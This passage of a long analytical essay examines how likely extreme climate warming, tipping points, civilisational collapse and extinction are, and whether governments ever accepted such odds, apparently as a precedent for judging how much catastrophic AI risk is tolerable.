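James Hansen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), where they put climate sensitivity at about 4.5 °C. Shipping rules sharply cut sulphur pollution from 2020, and the world then warmed unusually fast. Hansen and colleagues infer that the pollution had been offsetting more warming than the IPCC assumed. If so, the warming observed so far came from less net heating than scientists thought, and the climate must be more sensitive.

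Satellite measurements partly support this. They show that the gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it emits has widened quickly since 2001, and *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) finds that models with low sensitivity reproduce this trend worst. That is stronger evidence against a sensitivity of 2 °C than for one of 4.5 °C. Most climate scientists still think Hansen and colleagues' estimate is too high, and a few hot years are weak evidence compared with the record of ancient climates.

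However, even a small chance that they are right matters for the tail. A sensitivity of 4.5 °C is near the 90th percentile of the IPCC's distribution, so if they are right, the 3.4 °C that UNEP treats as a one-in-ten outcome would become roughly the expected one. The chance of exceeding 4 °C might then be around one in four. Giving this view a 10 percent chance of being correct, and otherwise using the lognormal curve above, would raise the overall chance of exceeding 4 °C from about 2 to about 4 percent. The 10 percent is arbitrary, but it shows that disagreement among experts can contribute as much to the tail as the standard distribution does.

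### What the carbon cycle could add

The oceans and plants currently absorb about half of human CO2 emissions, and they will absorb a smaller share if emissions stay high. Estimates of TCRE already include much of this effect.

The feedbacks that carbon budgets count separately, such as thawing permafrost, appear to add little warming compared with the extremes in the tail. At the upper end of the uncertainty range that Lamboll and colleagues use, these feedbacks release 123 billion tonnes of CO2 for each further degree of warming. Another 1.5 °C would therefore release about 185 billion tonnes, which would add less than 0.1 °C at the central estimate of TCRE. To add 1 °C, feedbacks would have to release about 2,200 billion tonnes, or more than 50 years of emissions at the current rate.

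Abrupt changes are harder to bound. For example, Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5 °C of warming combined with deforestation could tip the Amazon towards savannah. Simple climate models represent such shifts poorly, so the published odds may understate their effect. But most of their effect on temperature would come slowly, so they matter less for warming by 2100 than for warming in later centuries.

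### What if emissions exceed the projection?

Projections of warming under current policies assume that the policies in force will keep pushing emissions down for decades, rather than that emissions will stay as they are. Extending the carbon budgets of Forster and colleagues above 2 °C gives a budget of roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2026 for UNEP's implied median of about 2.5 °C. Spread over the rest of the century, that is about 27 billion tonnes a year, a third less than the world emits now.

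If emissions stayed at 42 billion tonnes a year until 2100, the same extended budgets would give median warming of about 3.1 °C. Climate Action Tracker reports that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their climate policies, and that new fossil fuel infrastructure and rising energy demand are still pushing emissions up. But it also thinks global emissions could be about to peak and then fall much faster than it had expected.

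Very roughly, the world would have to emit 4,700 billion tonnes to reach 4 °C if the climate responds as expected. That is 64 billion tonnes a year until 2100, one and a half times today's rate. If TCRE is at the top of its likely range, 3,300 billion tonnes would be enough, or about 45 billion a year. So a fairly strong climate response and emissions that fail to fall could together produce 4 °C, without either being extreme.

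It is therefore important to know whether a probability covers uncertainty about both emissions and the climate's response. Many projections fix a path for emissions and vary only the response. In 2021, the IPCC did this for SSP2-4.5, an intermediate scenario that leads to about as much warming as current policies. Its best estimate for 2081–2100 was 2.7 °C, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. UNEP's current-policy odds also mainly reflect uncertainty about the response to a projected path. Such distributions show how much warming to expect if emissions follow the assumed path.

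Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and colleagues varied emissions as well in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017). They split emissions into population, income per person and the CO2 emitted per dollar of income. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each country's history, projected all three forward many times, and converted the resulting emissions into warming. Median warming by 2100 was 3.2 °C, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C. Peiran Liu and Raftery updated the forecast in 2021, in a paper on how much faster countries would have to cut emissions to stay below 2 °C. The median fell to 2.8 °C and the range narrowed to 2.1 to 3.9 °C.

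The update changed the tail far more than the median. If both forecasts are treated as lognormal distributions, the chance of exceeding 4 °C fell from about 19 percent to about 4 percent in four years. The 2021 figure includes uncertainty about emissions, so it is a better guide to the total risk than the UNEP-based figures, though it is older.

Raftery's model extrapolates past trends, which already include the effects of climate policies, so it isn't strictly a forecast of current policy. It can represent a new law or a collapse in the price of solar panels only through their eventual effects on the data. Frank Venmans and Ben Carr wrote *Literature-informed likelihoods of future emissions and temperatures* (2024) for people who have to plan for future temperatures, such as engineers deciding how high to build a dyke. They reviewed expert surveys, the costs of cutting emissions, trends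 in technology and the supply of fossil fuels. They concluded that emissions far above current-policy projections are relatively unlikely, and so are emissions far below the levels governments have pledged. Their method relies more on judgement than Raftery's, but it can account for reasons the future might differ from the past.

### The dispute over the highest-emission scenarios

The long argument over how much probability to assign to very high emissions has mostly been about a scenario called RCP8.5. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of possible emissions without new climate policy, but many researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", and a large share of studies on climate damage used it. Under its successor, SSP5-8.5, the IPCC's best estimate of warming by 2081–2100 was 4.4 °C, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. If emissions were expected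 to follow that scenario, warming would be more likely than not to reach 4 °C.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued against this usage in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). RCP8.5 requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which may be more coal than can be recovered, and cheap renewables have made that increasingly implausible. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that it had matched total emissions between 2005 and 2020 to within 1 percent, and that it was still the closest match to the emissions expected up to mid-century under the policies then in force. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the scenario.

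Hausfather and Peters have the stronger case about the tail in 2100. Even a perfect match up to 2050 would be weak evidence about the following decades, when RCP8.5 emissions climb past 100 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, well over twice the current level. In 2021 the IPCC gave such high emissions a low likelihood, and the researchers who designed the scenarios for its next assessment, led by Detlef van Vuuren, have since dropped them as implausible.

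Warming could exceed 4 °C even if emissions stay below those in RCP8.5. The IPCC also studied a less extreme scenario, SSP3-7.0, in which countries compete instead of cooperating and emissions roughly double by 2100. Its best estimate of warming in that scenario was 3.6 °C, with a very likely range of 2.8 to 4.6 °C, which implies about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C. If such a path had a 5 percent chance of occurring, it would add a little over one percentage point to the overall chance of exceeding 4 °C.

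### What became of the 10 percent chance of 6 °C

In their book *Climate Shock* (2015), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman gave a much more alarming estimate, a roughly 10 percent chance that warming would eventually exceed 6 °C. The figure still circulates, partly because Weitzman was known for arguing that such unlikely but extreme outcomes should dominate the economics of climate change.

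Wagner and Weitzman started from an International Energy Agency projection that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of CO2 by 2100. That is two and a half times the pre-industrial level of 280, or 1.32 doublings. Warming would then exceed 6 °C only if climate sensitivity were above 6 ÷ 1.32, or about 4.5 °C, which was the top of the IPCC's likely range at the time. They assumed a lognormal distribution with about a 78 percent chance that the true value fell within that range and an 11 percent chance that it was higher.

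Scientific progress in ruling out very high sensitivities explains little of why today's figures are lower. The IPCC narrowed its range in 2021 mostly by raising the bottom, and the middle moved up to 3 °C. A lognormal curve fitted to the newer range still leaves about a 9 percent chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C.

Lower expected emissions made a bigger difference. The intermediate scenario that resembles current policies leads to the equivalent of about 600 to 650 parts per million of carbon dioxide. At those concentrations, 6 °C of warming requires a climate sensitivity of about 5 to 5.5 °C, and the chance falls to between 3 and 5 percent.

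The rest of the gap comes from the different time horizons. Wagner and Weitzman calculated the warming that would follow if concentrations stayed at 700 parts per million until the oceans had fully warmed, which takes centuries. UNEP and Climate Action Tracker give warming by 2100. The difference is greatest in the tail, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. By the end of the century, the intermediate scenario would have produced about 80 percent of its eventual warming if the sensitivity is 3 °C, but only about 60 percent if it is 5 °C. Warming of 3.5 °C in 2100 could therefore eventually reach almost 6 °C.

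Ten percent is therefore much too high an estimate of the current chance of 6 °C this century. Even the heaviest-tailed curve fitted to UNEP's figures gives about 0.1 percent. The chance of reaching 6 °C in later centuries could still be a few percent, but only if people let concentrations stay that high. If they stopped emitting CO2, the oceans and land would gradually absorb some of what is already in the air, and removing more of it would lower concentrations faster. That leaves future generations a long time to respond, whereas the chance of 4 °C by 2100 depends largely on decisions made in the next few decades.

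## From extreme warming to catastrophe

Warming of 4 °C has very roughly a 1 to 4 percent chance of happening this century, and the harm it would do depends on how ice, oceans, harvests and governments respond. It helps to separate four events of increasing severity: missing a temperature target, setting off an irreversible change in the Earth system, mass death or the collapse of civilisation, and human extinction. A more severe event can sometimes happen without the less severe ones. An ice sheet could pass the point of no return even if the world meets its temperature target, and a famine could kill hundreds of millions of people without the loss of any ice sheet.

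### A missed target

The chance of exceeding 2 °C is 33 percent if the world stops emitting once it has used up the 67 percent carbon budget. Under current policies, the chance is about 92 percent by 2100, according to the UN Environment Programme's 2025 estimate. These probabilities are the best founded of those for the four events, because scientists can check climate models against more than a century of measured warming. Exceeding 2 °C is also the mildest of the four events, and if the world kept to the carbon budget, most of the outcomes above 2 °C would be only slightly above it.

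### Irreversible changes in the Earth system

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface drops into warmer air and melts faster. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. The salt helps make the water dense enough to sink, so a weaker current delivers less salt and weakens further. Cooling the planet again would often not reverse such changes.

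Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, estimated the chance that at least one of four systems tips: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the AMOC or the Amazon rainforest. Their model describes each system by a number *x*, which is near −1 when the system is intact and near +1 when it has tipped. In simplified form, *x* changes according to

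Rate of change of *x* = (−*x*³ + *x* + 0.385 × warming ÷ threshold + influence of the other systems) ÷ tipping time

Without warming, *x* rests at −1. Warming pushes it upwards, and once warming passes the threshold, the resting point on the intact side disappears, so *x* drifts towards +1. Because the drift takes time, a system can survive a brief overshoot.

Nobody knows the thresholds, tipping times or interactions precisely, so Möller and colleagues ran the model with 11,000 combinations of values for each of the nine temperature paths in every emission scenario. The tipping risk is the share of runs in which at least one system has tipped by a given date.

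If the world follows the policies of 2020 until 2100 and then brings warming back down to 1.5 °C, the risk is 45 percent by 2300, with a range of 23 to 71 percent depending on how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The risk is 76 percent after 50,000 years, which is how long the model takes to settle.

That scenario peaks at 3.3 °C, which is hotter than today's projections for 2100. A cooler scenario, in which governments keep their 2020 pledges until 2100, peaks at 2.7 °C and has a 30 percent risk by 2300 (range 10 to 56 percent). This is probably the better guide to current policies, provided people bring temperatures down after 2100. Each extra tenth of a degree of peak warming adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points of risk when the peak is below 2 °C, but more than 3 points when it is above 2.5 °C.

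Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025), in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, calculated the probability of tipping for each of 16 systems, including coral reefs and Arctic sea ice, in an intermediate scenario close to current policies. The widely quoted figure of 62 percent is the average of these probabilities, so it measures something different from the previous result. It means that about ten of the 16 systems would be expected to tip. The chance that at least one tips is far higher, at least 96 percent, because that is the probability for West Antarctica alone.

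In the simulations by Möller and colleagues, by contrast, the risk for each ice sheet stays below 11 percent until 2300. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Deutloff and colleagues ran theirs to 2500 and counted a system as triggered if warming ended up above its threshold, even if the ice would take thousands of years to melt. Möller and colleagues counted it only if the transition was more than half complete by the date in question, and they assumed temperatures would fall after 2100.

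The two studies agree more closely on faster systems, but they are not independent, because both take their thresholds from a 2022 literature review led by David Armstrong McKay. The review gives a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for each threshold. Deutloff and colleagues treated these as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, and call the percentiles "somewhat speculative". Möller and colleagues also took the strength of the interactions between systems from an expert survey. The percentages are therefore carefully calculated, but from inputs that are partly expert opinion.

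### Will the Atlantic circulation shut down?

Full climate models offer a partial check, because they simulate the ocean directly instead of assuming a threshold temperature. Most simulations stop at 2100, but in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (2025), Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues collected those that continue to 2300 or 2500. They counted the northern part of the AMOC as shut down when its flow fell below about 6 million cubic metres per second. The simulated flow in the late twentieth century was 14 to 26 million, depending on the model.

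The circulation shut down in all nine models run with high emissions. It also shut down in two of nine runs with low emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Only two models had long runs with intermediate emissions. One produced a shutdown in 2 of 14 runs and the other in none of 5.

Drijfhout and colleagues then noticed that the circulation eventually shut down in every long run with a flow below about 10 million cubic metres per second in 2100. They assumed the same would happen in the runs that end in 2100, which gives a shutdown in 70 percent of runs with high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. Drijfhout (2025), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the original paper's closing paragraph, which gave 67, 30 and 21 percent.

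The 25 percent for low emissions is close to the two in nine that researchers simulated. The 37 percent for intermediate emissions has much less direct support, since only 2 of the 19 long runs shut down. A share of model runs is also not quite a probability. Many climate models were developed from the same earlier models and share their errors, so nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent experiments would. The models leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland, which would weaken the circulation, but they may also overstate the circulation's response to cleaner air. Drijfhout and colleagues do not know whether the errors make a shutdown look too likely or too unlikely overall.

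Their results also differ from those of Möller and colleagues. The AMOC alone collapses in a quarter of their low-emission runs, but for a scenario that peaks at 1.7 °C, Möller and colleagues find a median risk of only 4 percent by 2300 that any of the four systems tips. One reason may be that Möller and colleagues allow for AMOC thresholds as high as 8 °C, whereas the circulation in some full climate models fails at much lower warming. Estimates from two respectable methods therefore differ by a factor of about six, even for an event that can be described with physics.

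Research in 2026 has improved the methods more than it has narrowed the range. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes the probability that global warming causes an AMOC collapse as "poorly constrained". It cites an experiment in which the AMOC collapsed in 2 of 10 runs under moderate emissions. This suggests a probability of 20 percent, but with so few runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 56 percent. Rare-event methods are meant to reduce this uncertainty by concentrating computing time on the runs heading for collapse. So far, researchers have mostly applied them to simpler models. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reports one such estimate, a 15 percent chance of a partial collapse within 100 years, from a model that represents the Atlantic as a few connected boxes.

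Tipping would do serious damage, but most of it would come slowly. Möller and colleagues cite a sea-level rise of at least 2 to 3 metres over 2,000 years if warming exceeds 1.5 °C, which would submerge many coastal cities. Tipping systems would also add little further warming. Deutloff and colleagues estimate that carbon from the Amazon and permafrost would add about 0.2 °C by 2300 in their intermediate scenario, and at least 0.9 °C by 2500 in the worst 5 percent of cases.

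A shutdown of the AMOC is a more plausible route to a humanitarian disaster. The ocean north of 45°N would release less than a fifth of the heat it does now. Northwest Europe could cool sharply, and tropical rain belts would move, which would threaten people who depend on monsoon harvests. But the change would probably take 50 to 100 years, and the number of deaths would depend on what farmers and governments did in that time, which climate models do not simulate.

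### Mass death or civilisational collapse

No study gives this event a probability based on evidence comparable to that for warming or even for tipping points. The best-known call to fill this gap is *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Chi Xu and colleagues. They propose defining a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They use "decimation" for a loss of at least 10 percent.

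Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected such outcomes, partly because the Paris targets drew attention to 1.5 and 2 °C and partly because climate scientists fear sounding alarmist. In searches of IPCC reports, warming of 3 °C or more came up much less often than its likelihood would justify.

The argument for taking catastrophe seriously rests mainly on cascades, in which one failure sets off others. In a simple case, a cyclone knocks out the power and a heatwave then kills people who can't cool their homes. On a larger scale, crop failures could raise food prices, bring down weak governments and start wars. If emissions and population growth are high, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Many of these places are in countries that are already unstable. Kemp and colleagues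 also worry that a hotter climate would make it harder to recover from a separate disaster such as a nuclear war.

History gives some support to this view, since droughts and other climate shocks seem to have contributed to the fall of many states. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) describes how the Maya city of Caracol survived one drought with little sign of trouble but broke down during a later, similar one. The main difference was that war and inequality had weakened the city by the second drought. The case shows that moderate climate change can help to destroy a vulnerable society, but also that the size of a shock is a poor predictor of the outcome.

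Some figures used to support the case overstate the risk. Kemp and colleagues give an 18 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, roughly twice what the IPCC's range implies. Kemp also presents Wagner and Weitzman's 10 percent chance of 6 °C as a forecast for the end of this century, but their estimate was for warming over several centuries. Correcting these errors lowers the estimated probability of extreme warming, but it weakens the argument about cascades much less, because cascades could also happen at 2 or 3 °C.

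Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, dispute the claim that research has neglected extreme warming. The most extreme emission scenarios account for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. However, Kemp and colleagues are right that little research goes beyond direct effects, such as maize yields in a very hot world, to study how a food crisis might bring down a government.

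The stronger objection is that projected economic growth exceeds projected climate damage. For warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100, Burgess and colleagues cite damage of about 2 to 15 percent of world output. Even in a pessimistic scenario for economic growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries over the same period. A country whose income doubled and then fell by 15 percent would still be 70 percent richer than before, and richer countries are better at surviving droughts and storms. Kemp and colleagues reply that the models behind such estimates have well-known flaws. The models extrapolate from small past changes in weather and economic conditions, so they would be unlikely to reveal a breakdown even if one were coming. These flaws are a good reason not to treat 15 percent as the worst case, but they are not evidence that a breakdown will happen.

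John Halstead made the most detailed case against collapse in his book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). He argued that very high emissions had become unlikely and that, at the warming now expected, better farming would raise harvests more than climate change would lower them. He also argued that even much greater warming would leave large areas where people could live and grow food. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and found it "hard to see" how even extreme warming could lead directly to civilisational collapse.

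Kemp objects that this replaces the question of whether civilisation could collapse with the easier question of whether large-scale farming would remain possible. The objection is serious because people can starve even when the world has enough food, and governments can collapse long before harvests fail. Halstead did consider indirect effects, above all war between great powers, but judged climate change to be a fairly weak cause of it compared with other sources of rivalry. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much climate change raises the risk of war and state failure. Existing studies mainly cover civil conflict and past variations in weather, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to a world at 3 °C of warming.

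### A 5 percent chance of catastrophe?

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues offer a short calculation. They list five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one produces a catastrophe is

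1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

This calculation is meant as an illustration and should not be cited as an estimate. The 99 percent is an assumption, and using 99.9 percent instead would give a result of 0.5 percent. More importantly, the formula treats a failure in any single layer as enough for catastrophe, yet high emissions kill few people unless the climate responds, the impacts are severe and societies fail to cope. If all five layers had to fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance, the probability would be one in ten billion. The truth must lie between these extremes, because a failure in one layer can cause failures in others, and a severe failure in one layer can lead to catastrophe even if another fails only mildly.

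Another way to structure the problem is to combine the chance of extreme warming with the chance of catastrophe at each level of warming:

P(catastrophe) = P(above 4 °C) × P(catastrophe if above 4 °C) + P(below 4 °C) × P(catastrophe if below 4 °C)

Suppose that warming has a 2 percent chance of exceeding 4 °C this century. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent above that threshold and 0.1 percent below it, the total chance is about 0.3 percent. If those chances are 30 percent and 1 percent instead, the total is about 1.6 percent, and well over half of it comes from cases where warming stays below 4 °C. Climate scientists can estimate the chance of exceeding 4 °C, but the chances of catastrophe used here are invented, and no existing data could show which pair is closer to the truth.

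### Extinction

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. This is the most often cited estimate for the worst outcomes. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The implied chance of extinction alone is therefore lower.

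Ord considered whether warming could directly destroy humanity, through a runaway greenhouse effect that would boil away the oceans, large releases of methane, or the burning of all fossil fuels. He concluded that even extreme warming would leave many coastal and upland areas habitable, and he found no known mechanism that would clearly destroy humanity. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 allows for mistakes in this reasoning and for mechanisms nobody has thought of. It is a personal judgement informed by the science, and he warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

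Kemp considers Ord's precise figure of 1 in 1,000 "largely baseless". He objects that "potential" is too vague to define a measurable event, that humanity could go extinct without Earth becoming uninhabitable, and that Ord neglects indirect effects. The last objection is only partly fair. Ord discussed climate change separately as a factor that could make other catastrophes more likely, so he did not mean the figure to cover a nuclear war that began over water or migration.

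Kemp imagines a future in which countries disagree over spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The dispute leads to nuclear war, the spraying stops, temperatures jump and an escaped virus spreads among the survivors. Climate change is essential to this scenario, but weapons and disease cause most of the deaths. Someone who attributes those deaths to climate change will estimate a much higher climate risk than someone who attributes them to nuclear war, even if both expect the same future.

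Other estimates are lower. Halstead struggled to get the chance of direct extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time, and guessed that the risk of existential catastrophe through indirect effects was similar. Ord said in 2024 that the risk had fallen since he wrote the book, because very high emissions and a very sensitive climate had both become less likely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also links the narrower range for climate sensitivity to a lower chance of global catastrophe, though it notes that large uncertainties remain. Kemp says nobody knows whether climate change could lead to extinction.

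### How far the probability falls

The table uses current policies throughout where an estimate exists.

| Event | Probability | Period | Source | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming exceeds 2 °C | about 92% | by 2100 | UN Environment Programme | Climate models checked against measurements |
| At least one of four major systems tips | 30–45% | by 2300 | Möller and colleagues | Simple model with thresholds partly from expert judgement |
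| Mass death or civilisational collapse | no evidence-based estimate; 0.3–1.6% in the illustration above | this century | none | Judgement |
| Existential catastrophe, including extinction | about 0.1% | next 100 years | Ord | Judgement |
| Direct extinction | below about 0.001% | all time | Halstead | Judgement, with some modelling |

Missing the target is about 900 times as likely as Ord's existential catastrophe. Researchers have models for the step from a missed target to a tipping point, but that step accounts for only a factor of two or three. The remaining factor of 300 to 450 depends on judgements about how people would cope.

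Möller and colleagues' estimate of the chance that a system tips also covers a period almost two centuries longer than the UN Environment Programme's estimate of the chance that warming exceeds 2 °C. The chance of tipping by 2100 would be lower than 30 to 45 percent, so the first drop in probability is steeper than it looks and the next is less steep.

If the world keeps to the 67 percent carbon budget, the tipping risk might be anywhere from a few percent, as in the low-emission scenarios of Möller and colleagues, to a quarter, the share of model runs in which the AMOC shuts down. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the risk of mass death or extinction in that world.

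## Checking whether anyone accepted these odds

Under current policies, the world has about a 92 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C by 2100. This is a precedent for tolerating catastrophic risk from AI only if somebody with the authority to accept the climate risk judged it worth taking. Otherwise, it is only evidence that governments failed to prevent that risk.

Four questions help to tell acceptance from failure. Did anyone state the odds? Did a body entitled to decide for the people at risk choose those odds? Did those people know the odds? Did the body stand by its choice once the consequences were clearer? A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing the chance of dying has accepted the risk by all four tests, but someone who breathes polluted air because they can't afford to move has barely accepted it.

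### Where the two-in-three figure came from

The figure comes from the IPCC's 2001 assessment, which defined "likely" as a 66 to 90 percent chance. The IPCC later dropped the upper limit. The scale was meant to describe how sure scientists were of their findings, such as whether heatwaves had become more common, and not to set an acceptable level of risk.

European Union ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996 without attaching a probability to it. In 2009, the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050 would carry a 25 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would carry a 50 percent chance. They also found that halving global emissions by 2050, as the G8 group of large economies had proposed, would leave a 12 to 45 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

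Their headline odds of success were therefore three in four and one in two. The German Advisory Council on Global Change used their results that year to recommend a global emissions budget with a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C. In 2010, UNEP's first Emissions Gap Report compared countries' pledges with pathways that had a "likely" chance of doing so.

The word "likely" then entered UN decisions, as the texts quoted in *The Climate Change Act* (Bassi, Ward and Zenghelis, 2013) show. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments recognised a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, and at Cancún in 2010 they adopted that limit as a goal. Neither text gave a probability. At Durban in 2011, governments noted "with grave concern" that their pledges fell short of pathways with "a likely chance" of keeping warming below 2 °C or 1.5 °C.

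The Durban decision is the closest governments have come to jointly stating odds, but it is weak evidence that they accepted a one-in-three chance of failure. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent, and the governments used the word to criticise their own pledges. They could object that the pledges fell short of this minimum without agreeing that meeting it would be enough.

No UN decision in this history includes an argument that two-thirds was the right level of safety. Scientists needed a threshold for their calculations and took a familiar one from the IPCC's vocabulary, and negotiators then adopted the scientists' wording.

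### What the Paris Agreement leaves open

The Paris Agreement strengthened "below 2 °C" to "well below 2 °C" but doesn't specify a probability of meeting that target. Scientists have to choose one themselves to determine which emission pathways comply.

Many analysts kept the older convention, under which a pathway qualifies if it has at least a 66 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2022), in *An emission pathway classification reflecting the Paris Agreement climate objectives*, argue for 90 percent. They reason that analysts had interpreted "below 2 °C" using the IPCC's "likely" category, and that because governments then chose stronger words, analysts should use the next category, "very likely", which starts at 90 percent.

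Their reading would disqualify many pathways that people associate with the 2 °C goal. The IPCC's 2022 report placed 343 scenarios in the category "limit warming to 2 °C (>67%)". None of them has a 90 percent chance of staying below 2 °C, and the typical one has a 23 percent chance of exceeding it. Even in the strictest category, which keeps warming close to 1.5 °C, only 58 of the 114 scenarios have a 90 percent chance of staying below 2 °C.

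The argument has a gap, because the treaty doesn't tie "well below" to the IPCC's scale. The words could also mean a lower temperature. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a separate body from the one that proposed the two-in-three budget, interpreted them as 1.75 °C and still used a 67 percent chance of staying within that limit.

These two stricter readings allow similar emissions. Interpolating between the budgets of Forster and colleagues gives about 470 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2026 for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.75 °C, and 440 to 600 billion for a 90 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. Both are well below the roughly 860 billion that the old convention allows.

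Schleussner and colleagues acknowledge that no classification is objectively correct and that all of them involve value judgements. On either reading, the odds come from analysts interpreting the treaty, not from the governments that signed it.

Governments have sometimes rejected odds as too poor. According to Schleussner and colleagues, government delegates reviewing the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C indicated that they did not consider "high overshoot" pathways compatible with that goal. Such pathways have at most a 33 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.5 °C. Rejecting those odds doesn't mean the governments approved a 67 percent chance of success.

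Some of the people most at risk objected to the 2 °C limit itself. The Alliance of Small Island States campaigned for 1.5 °C before and during the Copenhagen conference, because rising seas could make low-lying islands uninhabitable even if the world stayed within 2 °C. At Cancún, governments agreed to review whether to tighten the limit. The scientists and officials who took part concluded in 2015 that warming of up to 2 °C should not be treated as safe, and the Paris Agreement then included 1.5 °C as the level to aim for.

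When UNEP reported in September 2026 that the world would exceed 1.5 °C, Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, spoke of the emotion among people who had "fought so hard" for that limit (Changemakr Asia, *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot*, 2026). Palau and other island states signed the Paris Agreement, but their signatures don't establish consent, because a small country that signs a compromise shows only that it prefers the compromise to having no agreement.

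### Britain's limit on the chance of 4 °C

The clearest official limit on extreme warming came from the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the British government and Parliament. In 2008, it had to recommend how far Britain should cut its emissions by 2050. The Committee on Climate Change's *Building a Low-Carbon Economy* gives the decision rule that it used:

- keep warming close to 2 °C
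- keep the probability of 4 °C very low, at less than 1 percent.

The first condition refers to the middle of the distribution. In the slides for *UK Committee on Climate Change*, Brian Hoskins, a meteorologist and member of the Committee, explains that the "50:50 level" should be close to 2 °C. The second condition is a chance constraint, a rule that a limit must hold with at least a set probability. Here, warming must stay below 4 °C with a probability of more than 99 percent.

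To apply the rule, the Committee designed several paths in which global emissions peaked in 2016 or 2028 and then fell at different rates. Jason Lowe of the Met Office, Britain's weather and climate service, ran them through the climate model MAGICC. He varied the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean, the strength of carbon-cycle feedbacks, and climate sensitivity to get a distribution of warming for each path.

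The Committee preferred two paths that peaked in 2016, after which CO2 emissions fell by 3 or 4 percent a year. The world would then emit 20 to 24 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2050, or 2.1 to 2.6 tonnes per person if divided equally. For Britain, that meant a cut of at least 80 percent from 1990 levels. Parliament wrote the 80 percent target into law in November 2008 with almost no opposition.

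The British rule allows about a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C but less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 4 °C. For estimating the official tolerance of extreme climate risk, 1 percent or less is therefore a better starting point than one in three. The implied tolerance for catastrophe through such warming is lower still, because 4 °C would not necessarily cause mass death or the collapse of civilisation.

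However, a distribution can meet both conditions and still leave a substantial chance of exceeding 3 °C. That chance is about 9 percent for a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 °C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 4 °C. Hoskins describes the second condition more strictly, as a very low probability of reaching "3-4 °C", but doesn't give a number for that probability.

### Did the British pathway miss 2 °C?

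In 2011, the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Alice Bows put the chance that the Committee's recommended path would exceed 2 °C at around 60 percent, although British ministers had said that the world must not exceed that level. A slide by the physicist Myles Allen, which Hoskins includes, gives the path a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C, compared with 30 percent for the budget that the German advisers had recommended.

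The choice of base year made the path look more ambitious than it was. The Committee described it as a 50 percent cut in global emissions, which is correct for the slower of its two preferred paths when measured from 2007. Measured from 1990, the same path cuts emissions by only 34 percent.

The Committee could reply that it had promised only to get "close to" 2 °C. Alex Bowen and Nicola Ranger, economists at the London School of Economics, discussed a similar rule in *Mitigating climate change through reductions in greenhouse gas emissions* (2009), which would limit the chance of exceeding 2 °C to 50 percent and the chance of exceeding 4 °C to much less than 5 percent. They thought an even chance of staying below 2 °C might be the best the world could still achieve. If the Committee reasoned the same way, its 50 percent reflected what seemed possible, and only the limit on 4 °C expressed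 a judgement about how much risk was acceptable.

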